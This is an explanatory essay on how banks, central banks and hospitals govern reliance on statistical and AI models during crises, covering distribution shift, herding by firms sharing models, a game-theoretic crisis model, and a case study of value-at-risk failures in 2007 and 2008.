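# Governing reliance on AI systems whose models may break down in crises

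## What it means to rely on a model in a crisis

Banks, central banks, hospitals and many other institutions use models to make decisions, and increasingly those models are AI systems. A bank's model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, a central bank's model forecasts inflation a year or two ahead, and a hospital's model ranks patients by the chance that they will get worse overnight. People build these models from past records, so the models work to the extent that the present resembles those records. It usually does, but it may not in a financial crash or a pandemic, when a wrong decision does far more harm than on an ordinary day. Governing reliance on models means deciding how closely an institution follows a model's output, who may depart from it, and what replaces the model if it breaks down.

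### Models and model risk

Much of the vocabulary for describing reliance on models comes from banking. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two researchers in the US Federal Reserve System, points out that bank supervisors have the most mature version of model risk management, though nothing in it is specific to finance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. A formula that estimates a firm's chance of default from its debts and payment history is a model in this sense. A spreadsheet that adds up the firm's loans and a program that rejects every unsigned application are not, because they don't use statistical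 or economic theory.

This definition fits a system that produces a number and leaves the rest to people, but AI systems can do more. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, lists content, recommendations and decisions alongside predictions as outputs of an AI system. A generative system, which produces text or other content on request, can write the memo that argues for a loan. An agentic system, or agent, can take a series of steps by itself and operate other software, so it can also pay out the loan. In the speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that these systems created content on request at the start of the decade, that developers explicitly trained them to reason through requests from late 2024, and that they can now chain actions together on their own.

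Nagaraj and Lee explain why the last step matters. When a credit model gets an estimate wrong, some time usually passes before the bank loses money, and someone may review the estimate or reverse the decision before then. An agent's mistake takes effect in the world directly, so its severity is judged by how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them, rather than by how wrong the output was.

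The US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance, reasoning that both are new and changing fast, but kept other kinds of AI in. That distinction is less useful for questions of reliance. A loan officer with ten minutes to approve a recommendation is in much the same position whether it came from a forty-year-old statistical technique or a language model. So "model" here means any quantitative method, including AI systems, that turns input data into estimates, forecasts or recommendations.

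Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions that rest on a model's output, either because the output is wrong or because people misuse it. Both parts of this definition come from the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the 2026 text replaced. Wrong output is the familiar case, as when a model puts a firm's chance of default at 1 percent and it is really 4. Misuse is harder to spot because the model may be working as its builders intended. Suppose a bank has a good model of which customers will default over the coming year, and a manager uses it to pick whose credit to cut this week. The estimates are sound, but the model wasn't built for that decision. The regulators kept this point in 2026, noting that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if someone misapplies it. They also narrowed the harm from adverse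 consequences to "adverse financial consequences". The broader 2011 definition suits a hospital better, because the person harmed by a bad ranking there is a patient.

A crisis blurs the line between wrong outputs and misuse as sources of risk. A model fitted to a calm economy becomes a misused model when the economy stops being calm, even if nobody has changed the model or decided to use it differently. Its outputs go wrong at about the same time. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because repairing a model to correct its outputs may take months, while an institution can stop misusing it the same day.

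### Crises and distribution shift

Here, a crisis is a period of high stakes and little time whose conditions are rare in, or absent from, the data used to build a model. The weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 fit this definition, as does March 2020, when governments closed large parts of their economies within days and hospitals filled with patients who had a disease missing from all earlier records. Saturday nights in a hospital emergency department also combine high stakes with little time, but they do not fit the definition if a model was trained on several years of them, because its past performance is then a fair guide to the next one.

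The unfamiliar conditions of a crisis are an example of distribution shift, a statistical term for a difference between the conditions in which people built a model and those in which they use it. Let x be the model's inputs, such as a firm's debts and payment record, and y the outcome to be predicted, such as whether the firm defaults. The historical cases follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. A shift has occurred if new cases follow a different distribution, Q(x, y). A model's past accuracy was measured on cases from P, so it indicates accuracy on Q only to the extent that the two distributions are similar. In the first days of a crisis, nobody has enough cases from Q to tell how similar they are.

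A model can slowly lose accuracy without a crisis, as a bank's customers get older, a hospital buys a new scanner, or firms change how they pay their bills. Nagaraj and Lee cite this drift as the reason to check a model continuously instead of once. When drift is slow, the checks have time to work. Errors accumulate, somebody notices, and the builders refit the model on newer data. A crisis compresses this whole process into days or hours, and each error in the meantime does more harm.

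### Four degrees of reliance

Two institutions can run the same model and depend on it to very different extents. For example, a bank might use an AI system to recommend credit limits, the most it will lend to each business customer. The bank could give these recommendations any of four kinds of authority.

| Degree of reliance | What happens if nobody acts | In the credit-limit example |
|---|---|---|
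| People consult the output | Nothing; someone still has to form a view | An officer reads the recommendation alongside the firm's accounts and sets a limit |
| The output is the default | Nothing, but whoever acts starts from the output and needs a reason to leave it | The recommended figure is already in the form, and an officer signs or amends it |
| The output binds unless someone intervenes | The output takes effect at a set time | The new limit applies from six o'clock unless an officer stops it |
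| Software carries out the output | The output takes effect at once | The system changes the limit, and officers find the change in a log |

A default takes effect only if an officer signs it, whereas a binding output takes effect unless an officer objects. A distracted or absent officer therefore holds up a default but lets a binding output through. Under automatic execution, the output takes effect before anyone can object.

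Engineers have been drawing up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars belong to the same family. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. At the observer level, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. These scales sort systems by what their designers allow them to do, whereas the four degrees above sort them by what the institution does with the output, which can change while the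 system stays the same.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2026, and 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these, 80 percent used agents for decision support, 46 percent had agents that carried out actions within preset rules, 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could report more than one kind. No more than 9 percent expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

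Those numbers are probably reassuring about the top of the scale, at least among the firms that answered. But the survey's "decision support" category does not distinguish an officer who weighs a recommendation from one who signs whatever is in the form, and most of the trouble in a crisis is likely to arise within this category.

### How advice becomes a decision

Go back to the credit limits. Banks commonly break the expected loss on a loan into three factors:

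expected loss = probability of default × share of the money lost if default occurs × amount owed at default

Suppose the bank sets each limit so that the expected loss stays at $100,000. If a firm has a 1 percent chance of default and the bank would lose 40 percent of the loan in that case, the limit is $25 million, because 0.01 × 0.4 × $25 million is $100,000. The AI system estimates the probabilities of default, recalculates the limits every night and recommends changes, about 60 on a normal day. The bank has ten credit officers and a proper review takes 40 minutes, so the team can review 120 recommendations a day, twice the usual number. Formally, the officers can override any recommendation, and they reject a fair number.

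Then a crisis arrives, and customers everywhere delay their payments. The system learned from years in which a late payment usually meant that one particular firm was in trouble, so it raises its estimates across the board. Overnight it recommends 2,400 changes, and the bank's management wants new limits in force by the next evening. Ten officers working eight hours each have two minutes per recommendation. That is enough time to read it, but not to open the firm's accounts, phone its finance director and ask whether the late payments are a sign of trouble.

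Some of the recommendations are bad. One firm paid late only because its own customers did, and its real chance of default has barely moved, but the system now estimates it at 5 percent and cuts the firm's limit from $25 million to $5 million. If the firm has already borrowed more than that, the cut itself may cause a default. An airline that has paid every bill on time keeps its old limit even though its planes have just stopped flying. Because some limits are too low and others too high, the officers cannot fix the errors by raising or lowering every limit.

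Officers still sign, and the bank's written policy still treats the output as only a default. In practice, the output now stands unless someone happens to catch a problem within two minutes. The bank could have people review only the most important cases, but the quickest way to find those is to sort by the system's own risk estimates. The doubtful model would then determine which of its outputs people check, and the airline would be near the bottom of the list.

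Human approval can become a formality at any institution where the number of recommendations rises faster than the number of people who can review them, even if the reviewers are diligent and don't trust computers blindly. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list the prevention of "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at the approver level. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". Breeden also warned that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify market swings in a period of stress, a danger that no single bank can see by looking only at its own systems. If several banks' systems all cut the same firm's credit on the same night, the firm may be unable to borrow elsewhere.

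When software carries out a model's output directly, there may be no time to review it first. Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically that catching irreversible harm afterwards is no substitute for preventing it. Their result depends partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and their numerical parameters are illustrative. Still, the assumption describes automatic execution fairly well. If software cuts a firm's credit limit and the firm fails overnight, the bank can restore the limit the next morning but cannot easily revive the firm.

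### The problem that validation leaves open

An institution needs some reason to think a model works before relying on it, and the usual reason is the model's past performance. Validation, the independent examination of whether a model is sound and suited to its intended use, relies heavily on comparing past outputs with what then happened. More careful testers build the model without the most recent years of data and then check it against those years, but this evidence also comes from the past. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in benign times, because the data may not fully reflect more stressed conditions. Past performance is therefore least informative in a crisis, when an institution most needs to know whether to trust the model. In 2008 this problem affected both the value-at-risk models that banks used to estimate possible trading losses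 and the macroeconomic models of central banks.

Abandoning models would not clearly solve the problem. An experienced credit officer's judgement also comes from the past, sometimes from a shorter period than the model's data covers, and the officer in the example had only two minutes. A person can notice that planes have stopped flying, while a system that receives only payment records cannot. But a person can also panic or copy what other banks are doing. The practical question is how an institution should decide, in advance and then hour by hour, how much weight to give a model's output once the conditions behind its record no longer hold. Institutions have five main safeguards: validation before use, monitoring that can lead to a model's suspension, human overrides and adjustments, challenger models that run beside the one in use, and accountability for decisions.

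## Why models fail when conditions change

Four mechanisms of model failure matter most in a crisis: crises are rare in the data, averages hide the days when a model does badly, the relationships between inputs and outcomes change, and institutions acting on similar models change the system. Several can operate at once, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

### Crises are rare in the data

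A typical rich country has a financial crisis about once every 43 years, according to Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, who took the figure from an International Monetary Fund database. Suppose a bank builds a model on ten years of records from one country. If every year carries the same 1-in-43 chance of a crisis, the probability that the records contain no crisis is

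(42/43)^10 ≈ 0.79

or about 79 percent. Thirty years of records would give only an even chance of including a crisis, and a 95 percent chance would take almost 130 years. Crises don't really arrive at a constant rate, so these numbers are rough.

Pooling records from many countries adds less information about crises than the number of records suggests. Forty countries over ten years make 400 country-years, which should contain about nine crises. But if most of the nine began in the autumn of 2008, those are really one crisis observed in several places. More detailed records don't help much either. The financial system produces terabytes of data a day, but Daníelsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that the observations come from the middle of the range of outcomes, not the extremes. A bank that logs every trade to the microsecond may still have no record of how prices move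 when everyone sells at once.

Even if the records do include a crisis, the next one will differ in its details. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that an AI system given all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the coming crash. The elements of that crash were already present, but no earlier episode had connected them to a collapse. Lenders regulated by US states made subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), New York investment banks bought them, an insurer covered them through a London subsidiary, and towns across Europe ended up holding the securities. The size of the potential losses was no guide either. Daníelsson and colleagues calculate that subprime losses would have stayed below $250 billion in an extreme scenario, whereas the crash of October 1987 wiped about $600 billion off US shares and barely affected the wider economy.

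That argument fits systems that learn from tables of numbers better than it fits today's language models, whose training text includes histories of past crises. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that AI has no inherent advantage here, even with all the literature and data, because crises start where nobody is looking. This seems too strong, since a system that can process every bank's filings can look in more places than a team of supervisors. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) argue more convincingly in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that newer AI may produce predictions that go beyond historical experience, but that these will be untested and noisy. An institution can't check a forecast against events that have never happened, however capable the system that made it.

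### Averages hide the failure

Now suppose that a bank does have some crisis days in its records, and that it accepts a model only if the average error stays below 3 percent. One candidate has an error of 2 percent on 98 percent of days and 40 percent on the rest. Its average error is

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.96 + 0.80 = 2.76 percent

so it passes. In a year of 250 trading days, this model is badly wrong on five, which probably fall close together. A duller model with an error of 3.1 percent on every day, including those five, would fail the test. The first model's crisis error would have to exceed 52 percent before the average gave it away.

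The same arithmetic affects how developers build models, because most training methods work by lowering an average error. Cutting the error on ordinary days from 2 percent to 1.5 percent lowers the average by 0.49 percentage points, the same as cutting the error on crisis days from 40 percent to 15.5 percent. The improvement on ordinary days is usually far easier, since there are 49 times as many to learn from. Developers who focus on the average will therefore tend to produce a model that is better on ordinary days and about as bad as before in a crisis.

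An average also counts every day equally, although a mistake in a crisis does more harm. If a crisis day counted fifty times as much as an ordinary one, the first model's weighted average error would be about 21 percent. Both the weight of fifty and the equal weights of a plain average are arbitrary.

People come to trust the model in quiet periods and carry that trust into a crisis, when the model may be less reliable. Danielsson calls this mismatch "wrong-way risk", a term from banking.

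### The relationships change

The distribution of inputs and outcomes can shift in two ways. The inputs can become unusual, as when a hospital starts to see much older patients than before. Or the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change, so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. A model then gives wrong outputs even though every input is correct.

Suppose, to simplify the late-payment example, that a bank has 1,000 business customers. In a normal year, 40 of them pay late and 20 of those 40 default, while none of the others do. A model fitted to these records gives a late payer a 50 percent chance of default and everyone else a chance near zero. Then governments close the economy, and 600 customers pay late because money has stopped circulating. Of these, 60 default. Another 40 customers, including airlines, pay on time until the day they collapse. So 10 percent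 of the late payers default, as do 10 percent of the 400 who paid on time. Late payment no longer helps predict default, but the model still gives late payers a 50 percent chance of default and everyone else a chance near zero.

The model's stated confidence often stays the same too. Many models calculate their margin of error from the inputs and from parameters fitted to the old data, so a late payment during the shutdown produces the same estimate, with the same margin, as one the year before. The bank can see at once that late payments have jumped from 40 to 600, but until the defaults arrive, perhaps months later, it can't see that late payments no longer predict default as they used to.

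The relationships that models rely on change in a crisis partly because people's goals change. Daníelsson's rule of thumb is that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and on the last day they try to survive. Records of the 999 days show firms buying when prices look low, but on the last day the same firms may sell at almost any price. Governments change their behaviour too. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, authorities across Europe expected war and moved to shield their own markets, while investors and banks rushed to cut their debts. Daníelsson and colleagues rank the resulting crisis as the most significant financial crisis in history. Macroeconomists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique: relationships estimated under one policy may not hold after the policy changes.

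### When models change the system

In the three mechanisms above, models fail in a crisis that comes from outside, but models can also help cause a crisis. Daníelsson and colleagues distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside, like an asteroid hitting the City of London, from endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another. Nearly all risk models assume that risk is exogenous. This assumption does little harm as long as a firm is small and other firms act independently of it.

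Suppose 20 banks each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and each limits its estimated loss on a bad day to $10 million. Their models estimate a bad-day loss of 1 percent, so every bank is at its limit. Worrying news then makes prices swing, and the models' estimate rises to 2 percent. Each bank must now halve its holding. Suppose also that every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1 percent. One bank selling $500 million would lower the price by half a percent, but all 20 banks sell, and their combined sales of $10 billion lower it by 10 percent. That is five times the models' new estimate of a bad-day loss, and the banks' own selling caused it. The fall then enters the next day's data, the estimates rise again, and the banks have to sell more.

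Markets went through versions of this well before modern AI. Daníelsson cites the crash of 19 October 1987, to which programme trading and portfolio insurance (selling as prices fall to cap a loss) contributed. In August 2007, funds running the same quantitative strategies unwound them at the same time. Daníelsson expects AI to add to the danger, because most institutions are likely to run the same few models and buy data from the same few vendors. When they all sell, nobody is left to buy. Daníelsson and colleagues argued in 2019 that even genuine improvements in risk estimates make firms more alike, because better estimates converge on the same answer.

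Sharing a model makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if the model is no less reliable than the ones it replaces. Suppose 100 banks use 100 separate models, and each model goes badly wrong on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On average one bank is wrong each day, and the chance that ten or more are wrong on the same day is below one in a million. If all 100 banks instead use the same model, with the same 1 percent failure rate, the average is still one bank a day, but all 100 are wrong together on about one day in 100 and none are wrong on the rest. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result of this kind for agents built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which firms build their own applications. They show that the worst-case loss from the shared model stays above a fixed minimum however many agents there are.

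### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a crisis

The banks in the bond example follow a rule mechanically, but real institutions also try to guess what the others will do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) study this in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

The players are a large number of financial institutions, each too small to affect the outcome alone. After a shock, each one either runs, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or stays. A crisis happens if the share of institutions that run is larger than the system's strength θ, which is between 0 and 1. Staying costs c, and it pays b if there is no crisis. An institution therefore stays only if it thinks the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least c/b. If staying costs 40 and pays 100, it must put that chance at 40 percent or higher.

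Each institution has its own imperfect estimate of θ. Suppose one institution's estimate leaves its managers undecided about whether to run. They can't tell whether most others are more pessimistic or more optimistic than they are, so any share of runners from zero to 100 percent looks equally likely to them. The chance that the share of runners stays below θ is then θ. Managers are undecided when that chance equals c/b, so a crisis happens whenever θ is below c/b. In the example, a system that can survive 30 percent of institutions leaving will fail, but one that can survive 50 percent will not.

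AI changes three things in this game, and they have different effects.

Suppose AI gives each institution a more precise estimate of θ. The threshold stays at c/b, because an undecided institution still can't tell how its estimate ranks against the others', however small the errors. Crises are no more frequent, but they are more abrupt. When estimates are imprecise, some institutions stay by mistake in a weak system, which makes the collapse more gradual. With precise estimates, almost all institutions stay if θ is just above the threshold and run if it is just below.

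If all the institutions get the same estimate from the same sources, the undecided institution's reasoning no longer works, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen the same thing. The game then has several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player gains by changing its choice alone. Each institution does best to stay if it expects the others to stay, and to run if it expects the others to run, even when the system could survive the loss of 90 percent of them. The chance of a crisis can't be calculated from the model, because the outcome depends on which expectation takes hold.

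**Speed.** Suppose that a share µ of the institutions use AI and always get out in time if they decide to run, while the slower ones succeed only with probability p. The threshold becomes

(c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

where the bracket is the share of would-be runners who actually escape. Keep c/b at 0.4 and let p be one half. With no AI, a crisis needs θ below 0.2. If half the institutions use AI the threshold rises to 0.3, and if all of them do it reaches 0.4. If every strength between 0 and 1 were equally likely, full adoption would double the chance of a crisis from 20 to 40 percent.

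Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses, namely debt, shortages of ready cash and opacity. They also expect it to make markets calmer on ordinary days. After a small shock, investors do best by staying in the market, and even by buying from anyone who is selling, so AI systems would absorb the shock. After a large one, they do best by leaving first. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. Danielsson thinks that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

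### Which results depend on the assumptions

The effect of speed depends on p. If slow institutions always get out in time, p is 1, the bracket equals 1, and AI makes no difference to the threshold. In this model, human slowness protects the system because it traps people who would otherwise have left. Bank deposits, at least, may have little of this protection left. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day without the help of AI agents. The formula also counts only the speed of those who leave, whereas fast buyers or a fast central bank would have the opposite effect. Danielsson argues that a private AI system is more likely to run if the official response comes at human speed, and suggests that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount. In the model, that raises θ.

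The result that better private information leaves the threshold unchanged depends on the payoffs b and c being fixed. *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2014) lets the payoffs vary with the state of the economy and finds that better information can then make crises either more or less likely. In a speculative attack on a currency, success pays more when the economy is weaker, while a failed attack costs a fixed amount. Vague information makes extreme weakness seem possible, which encourages speculators to attack, so better information makes attacks rarer. In a standard model of a bank run, the payoff that varies is the one for staying with a bank that survives. Vague information makes a very good outcome seem possible, which encourages depositors to stay, so better information makes runs more likely. A claim that AI's superior information will stabilise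 or destabilise finance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of crisis.

The results about common information assume that institutions will share models and data. Danielsson has good reasons to expect this, since few companies can afford to build the most capable models, but this is still a forecast.

AI with better information could instead dampen panics. Many runs hit institutions that would have survived if people had stayed, and a system that can tell a sound bank from a failing one has no reason to leave the sound one early. In the speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) says that AI may make trading more correlated, but that AI agents that rely on data more than on market trends could mean fewer bubbles. The laboratory evidence is mixed. AI agents herded less than people in the experiments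 in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), but they caused viable banks to fail in 77 percent of the simulated runs in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026).

These findings may not conflict as much as they seem to. An investor who copies others into a bubble usually treats their choices as information about what an asset is worth, and an agent with good information of its own can ignore them. In a bank run, other depositors' choices change how much each depositor gets back, so an agent that ignored them would be making a mistake. When the bank is very strong or very weak, better information about its loans is enough to decide whether to withdraw. In between, the decision depends on forecasting what everyone else will do, and the records contain very little about how people behave in a crisis. The contrary view is probably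 right about small and familiar shocks but much less convincing about large ones, which is roughly what Danielsson and Uthemann predict.

### What more data can cure

The problem with averages is the easiest to fix and may not require new data. The bank in the example can already calculate the model's error on the worst 2 percent of days and report it separately. It needs more data only if those days are so few that the separate figure is mostly noise.

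More data only partly makes up for the rarity of crises. Longer histories and records from other countries can teach a model what crises have in common, and Daníelsson thinks crises share the same fundamentals, such as heavy borrowing and too little ready cash. A model could learn from this to recognise that a system is fragile, but it could not learn from past crises which new chain of mortgages, insurers and town councils will break next.

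When the relationships a model learned change, new data can correct it, but only once the outcomes are known. In the example of the 1,000 customers, the outcomes of 30 late payers would be enough to show that the model is wrong, because it predicts 15 defaults and only about three would occur. The bank has far more than 30 late payers, but it has to wait to find out whether they default. A hospital that predicts which patients will get worse overnight finds out the next morning, so it could discover the same kind of failure within days.

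More data helps least with failures caused by feedback from firms behaving alike. Adding more data of the usual kind can make this feedback worse by bringing firms' estimates closer together. To anticipate it, a bank would need to know what other institutions hold and what they would do under stress. Supervisors have some information about holdings, but firms' reactions are mostly unknown until the stress arrives. If a supervisor published a reliable forecast of those reactions, firms would read it and might react differently.

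## Value-at-risk models in the 2008 crisis

Before the crisis, most large banks measured their trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99 percent VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Bankers call each such day an exception, and they backtest a model by comparing its past estimates with the bank's actual gains and losses. VaR spread after J.P. Morgan published its own system in 1994, and from 1996 international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses (Nieppola, 2009, *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*). Banks also used VaR to limit how much risk traders could take.

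### How banks compute VaR

The simplest method assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average with a probability of 1 percent, so, ignoring the small average gain,

VaR at 99 percent = 2.33 × σ × W

where W is the value of the portfolio and σ is its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily percentage returns. A $100 million portfolio with a volatility of 1 percent has a VaR of $2.33 million. Banks estimate σ from past prices. Nieppola notes that most financial assets have fatter tails than the bell curve, meaning that extreme moves happen more often than it implies, so this method can understate risk.

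Historical simulation estimates VaR from past price movements instead of a bell curve. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 250 trading days, then ranks the results. One percent of 250 is 2.5, so the 99 percent VaR is roughly the third-worst loss. If the three worst losses are $4.1 million, $3 million and $2.4 million, the VaR is $2.4 million. It would still be $2.4 million if the worst loss were $40 million.

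With either method, a longer window of past days contains more bad days to learn from but gives more weight to old conditions.

### When volatility doubles

Suppose the volatility of the $100 million portfolio jumps overnight from 1 to 2 percent. The VaR is still $2.33 million, which is now less than 1.2 standard deviations, so losses exceed it on about 12 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

The estimate catches up slowly. After 20 trading days, a 250-day window contains 230 calm days and 20 turbulent ones, so the average variance (the square of the volatility) is

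(230 × 1² + 20 × 2²) / 250 = 1.24

The square root of 1.24 is 1.11, so the VaR has risen by only about 11 percent, although it should have doubled. Half a year into the turbulence, the VaR would be $3.68 million, and losses would still exceed it on about 3 percent of days.

A bank can react faster by giving recent days more weight. In one common method, each day's estimate of the variance is 94 percent of the previous estimate plus 6 percent of the latest squared return. The table compares typical results after 20 turbulent days.

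| Method | VaR after 20 days | Days on which losses exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 250-day window, normal distribution | $2.59 million | 10 percent |
| 250-day window, historical simulation | $2.72 million | 9 percent |
| Recent days weighted more heavily | $4.12 million | 2 percent |
| True volatility, if the bank knew it | $4.66 million | 1 percent |

The faster method also overreacts. A single 5 percent fall in an otherwise calm year would raise its VaR by 56 percent the next day, even if the market then settled.

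US share prices followed the pattern of this example in 2007. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, estimated that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 index averaged only 0.7 percent from 2004 to 2006. From mid-2007, a one-year moving average of volatility, typical of banks' models, was consistently lower than an estimate that gave more weight to recent days.

### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

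The Swiss bank UBS had losses that exceeded its 99 percent VaR on 16 days in the third quarter of 2007, its first such exceptions since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model would have produced fewer than one exception on average. Jorion collected the annual figures for five banks. The two investment banks among them reported VaR at 95 percent, a lower threshold that losses should exceed about 13 times a year.

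| Bank | Confidence level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99 percent | 3 | 0 | 29 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99 percent | 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99 percent | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Bear Stearns | 95 percent | 13 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95 percent | 13 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

In 2007, Goldman had fewer exceptions (days when losses exceeded value-at-risk) than its confidence level allowed for. So few exceptions could mean that a model was too cautious, as the counts of zero in 2006 also suggest. The number of exceptions also didn't show which banks were in danger. Lehman Brothers had three exceptions at 95 percent confidence in the third quarter of 2007, almost exactly the expected number, and went bankrupt a year later. Risk.net concluded in *Exceptions to the rule* that nobody could use exceptions to predict which banks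 would fail.

The best evidence on 2008 comes from *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), in which the Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen used the confidential daily results of five large US banks. They dated the crisis from June 2007 and followed the banks through its major events. During the crisis, losses exceeded the 99 percent VaR on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three of the banks, and on 5 and 10 percent at the other two. A rate of 10 percent means about 25 exceptions a year instead of the expected two or three. Before the crisis, the rates had been close to zero and the average VaR was about twice as large as it needed to be. The true crisis record was probably somewhat worse, because the banks' daily results included fees and interest, which offset some trading losses.

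### Why the estimates were too low

Reliance on data from calm markets explains a good part of the failure. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large firms by supervisors from five countries, found that replacing older market data with new data raised most firms' VaR by 30 to 80 percent. An increase of that size would not have been enough for UBS, whose losses exceeded its VaR on sixteen days in one quarter, or about one trading day in four. Under a bell curve, its VaR would have had to be about three and a half times as large to reduce that to 1 percent of days.

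The mortgage positions explain much of the rest. Banks pooled mortgage bonds into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and cut each pool into slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and reached the "super-senior" tranche at the top only after wiping out everything below it. Rating agencies gave the top tranches their highest grade, Aaa. Because the tranches had little price history of their own, some banks used the history of Aaa corporate bonds instead. UBS did this, and Jorion calls it an act of blind faith in the rating.

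A super-senior mortgage tranche behaves very differently from a top-rated corporate bond. Suppose the tranche starts to lose money only when losses on the pool exceed 30 percent. While the pool's losses are 2 or 5 percent, the tranche's price hardly moves, and it looks as safe as the bond. As losses approach 30 percent, the price starts to fall quickly. If the pool eventually loses 44 percent, the tranche loses 14 of its 70 points, or a fifth of its value. A corporate bond's value depends mainly on one company, but a national fall in house prices can damage every mortgage pool at once. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007.

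Illiquidity made VaR estimates less reliable in two ways. A one-day VaR estimates a bank's possible loss from one day's price moves, which assumes the bank could then sell, but by late 2007 some CDO tranches had no buyers at any reasonable price. The lack of trading also distorted the data. If nobody trades a security and the bank leaves its recorded price unchanged for months, the price history has almost no volatility and the VaR stays low. When the bank discovers the true price, it books the whole loss in one day. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some VaR exceptions came from such sudden revaluations.

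Incentives discouraged banks from looking closely at their risks. At UBS, the tranches spread through every unit of the bank because they paid noticeably more than its cost of borrowing and appeared to carry almost no risk. Other firms were under pressure to expand quickly or defend their market position, and some let business units exceed their balance-sheet limits. Jorion cites a finding by Gunter Löffler that the actual fall in US house prices would have been within the range forecast by standard statistical models. If so, at least part of the information was available and banks had little reason to use it. Supervisors use a "traffic-light" test to raise the capital requirements of banks with many exceptions, but *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) concluded that the penalties were too small to push banks towards the most reliable model.

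### Twenty-five standard deviations

Goldman's flagship hedge fund lost 27 percent of its value between the start of 2007 and August. David Viniar, the firm's chief financial officer, explained that it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if returns followed a bell curve. A loss of seven standard deviations would be expected on one day in about 3 billion years, and a loss of 25 on one day in about 10^135 years. They invited investors to decide whether they would prefer an incredibly unlucky manager or an incompetent one.

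They also anticipated the objection that real losses have fat tails, and answered that this was true but irrelevant because multiplying such a tiny probability by 10^100 still leaves it close to zero. That dismisses fat tails too quickly. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative to the bell curve, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but frequent enough for a bank to plan for. Fat tails alone still can't explain several such days in a row, which suggests that the standard deviation was out of date too. If volatility had risen fivefold since the bank measured it, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would have been a loss of five current ones.

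Partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called their losses a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats such remarks as evidence about the model, just as someone who measures a table with a ruler of doubtful accuracy may learn more about the ruler than about the table. Even someone who gave the fat-tailed distribution only a one-in-a-million chance of being right should drop the bell curve after a single loss of that size.

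### The banks' models against a simple rival

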